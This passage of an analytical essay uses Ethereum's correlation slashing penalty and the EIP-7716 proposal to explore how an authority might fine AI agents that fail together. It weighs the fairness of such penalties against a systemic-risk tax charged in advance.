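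Suppose the network has 40 million ETH at stake. A validator with 32 ETH that offends alone loses less than 0.0001 ETH under the formula. It also immediately loses 1/4096 of its stake, or about 0.008 ETH. Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from a company that runs validators, puts the penalties for missed duties while the validator waits to leave at about 0.05 ETH. The total is about 0.06 ETH, or 0.2% of the stake. If validators holding 10% of all stake offend together, each loses 30% of its stake under the formula, or 9.6 ETH out of 32. If the offenders hold a third or more of all stake, each loses its whole stake.

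The upgrade also sharpened the contrast by cutting the immediate penalty for a lone offender. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, that penalty used to be about 1 ETH, more than a hundred times the present amount.

The table shows the expected payment per agent under Ethereum's formula, assuming that each of the 1,000 agents has posted a deposit of 100 and ignoring the small fixed penalties. The last column shows the expected payment of the one agent that has its own model.

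| Rule | Every agent on its own model | Every agent on the common model | One agent on its own model, the rest on the common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten fines of 100 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| Every failing agent loses its deposit | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ethereum's formula | 0.76 | 5.00 | 0.26 |

With a limit of ten fines, leaving the common model raises an agent's expected payment from 0.05 to 4.75. Under Ethereum's formula, leaving lowers the expected payment from 5.00 to 0.26.

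Ethereum can enforce this rule because the evidence is in signed messages that software can check automatically, and the network already holds the money. An authority that fines AI agents would seldom have either advantage. Ethereum's formula adds up stakes rather than validators, so an operator gains nothing by splitting one large validator into many small ones. The authority could still copy this by basing penalties on the amount of harm or work affected, so that the number of registered agents made no difference.

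### Did operators diversify?

There is little evidence that the penalty has made operators choose more varied equipment or software. eth2book reports that no joint offence had led to a correlation penalty above zero, so operators have mostly had to imagine what one would cost. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that a penalty that applies only in a rare attack may not be enough to change behaviour.

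The post examined a more common problem, validators that miss a vote because they are offline. It compared pairs of validators in the same cluster, such as those of one large company, with pairs in artificial clusters that had similar failure rates. Short lapses coincided 78% more often in the real clusters, and longer outages 7% more often. The analysis is preliminary, and the post includes a request for others to replicate it.

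Penalties for being offline don't depend on how many others are offline unless the share passes a third of all stake. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), a draft proposal to change this, concludes that in normal times operators' only economic reason to diversify is to avoid having all their own validators fail at once. In December 2025, an outage linked to Prysm, one of the programs that validators run, took up to 29.8% of the stake offline. The correlation penalty for contradictory votes had already existed for years, so it had not prevented heavy reliance on one program.

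Under the proposal, the main penalty for being offline would be multiplied by

min(1 + 765 × e, 256)

where e is the share of stake offline in excess of its recent average. An unusual outage of 1% would raise the penalty about ninefold, and one of 10% almost 78-fold. If the outage continued, the average would catch up and the multiplier would fall. The charge would therefore fall mainly on validators that went offline together, and less on small operators that took longer to recover. dapplion and colleagues estimate that the December outage would have cost operators about 45 times as much under their rule, or roughly 240 ETH for each 1% of total stake they ran.

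That estimate assumes operators would not have changed their behavior, so it measures the strength of the incentive but not their response to it. Replies to the forum post raise the possibility that big operators would adapt most easily, since they can afford several programs and staff on call all night. One commenter warns that validators in Latin America and Africa, which already miss votes because of slow connections, might look like a failing group. A penalty meant to increase variety could then discourage operators from setting up there.

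### Is it fair to charge an agent for what others do?

When a penalty rises with the number of failures, the amount one agent pays depends on how many others fail. Two agents can make the same mistake with the same care, and one pays a hundred times as much because others failed that day. dapplion and colleagues acknowledge this "collateral damage to bystanders". If 40% of the stake went offline together, a validator offline for six hours for an unrelated reason would lose roughly three weeks of rewards. The network cannot distinguish validators in the failing group from others that are offline, so it applies the same penalty rate to all of them.

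In the table, about 0.25 of the independent agent's average payment of 0.26 comes from the chance that it fails when the crowd does. It still pays far less on average than it would on the common model, but it can lose its whole deposit by coincidence.

One defence of a penalty that rises with the number of failures is that each failure may do more harm when other agents have failed too. The adaptive charge on the crowded server rises for the same reason, since each job does more harm when more jobs are already there. Suppose N failures do 0.1N² units of harm in total, because customers can turn to a working agent when few have failed but not when most have. Then 50 failures do 250 units of harm, and one more adds about 10. A thousand failures do 100,000 units, and the last of them adds about 200. A penalty equal to that added harm is an ordinary Pigouvian charge. If every failure did the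 same harm regardless of the others, a rising penalty would be excessive unless it made up for offenders who escaped punishment.

The authority could also charge agents for the risk beforehand, as a tax on systemic risk does with banks. The tax depends on how much a bank is likely to add to losses in a crisis, and the bank pays it in good years too. In the example, an agent on the common model has a 5% chance of adding 200 of harm, so its tax would be 10. An agent on its own model would pay about 0.5, because an average of about 50 others fail when it does, whether or not they share a model.

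Each agent would know this price when it chose a model, and the agent with its own model would not lose its deposit because of a coincidence. A principal with assets of 20 could pay the tax of 10 but not a penalty of 200. The authority would also collect the tax before the failure, when it has no reason yet to grant an amnesty.

The disadvantage is that the authority has to estimate beforehand which agents will fail together, whereas Ethereum's formula only counts the failures that occur. One proxy is size, which is easy to measure. International rules already require the largest banks to hold extra capital, based on measures such as size, complexity and links to other banks. But that approach would miss Acharya and Yorulmazer's small banks, which add to the risk by copying a large one. A tax on AI agents that applied only to the biggest firms would have the same gap, since a thousand small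 firms can all run on one model. The tax could instead depend on which model an agent uses, but models from different companies also make many of the same errors, so the authority would have to test how often different models fail together.

The revenue from either charge should not go to the agents that kept working. dapplion and colleagues propose destroying the money, because a validator that received a share of its competitors' penalties could profit by causing their outage.
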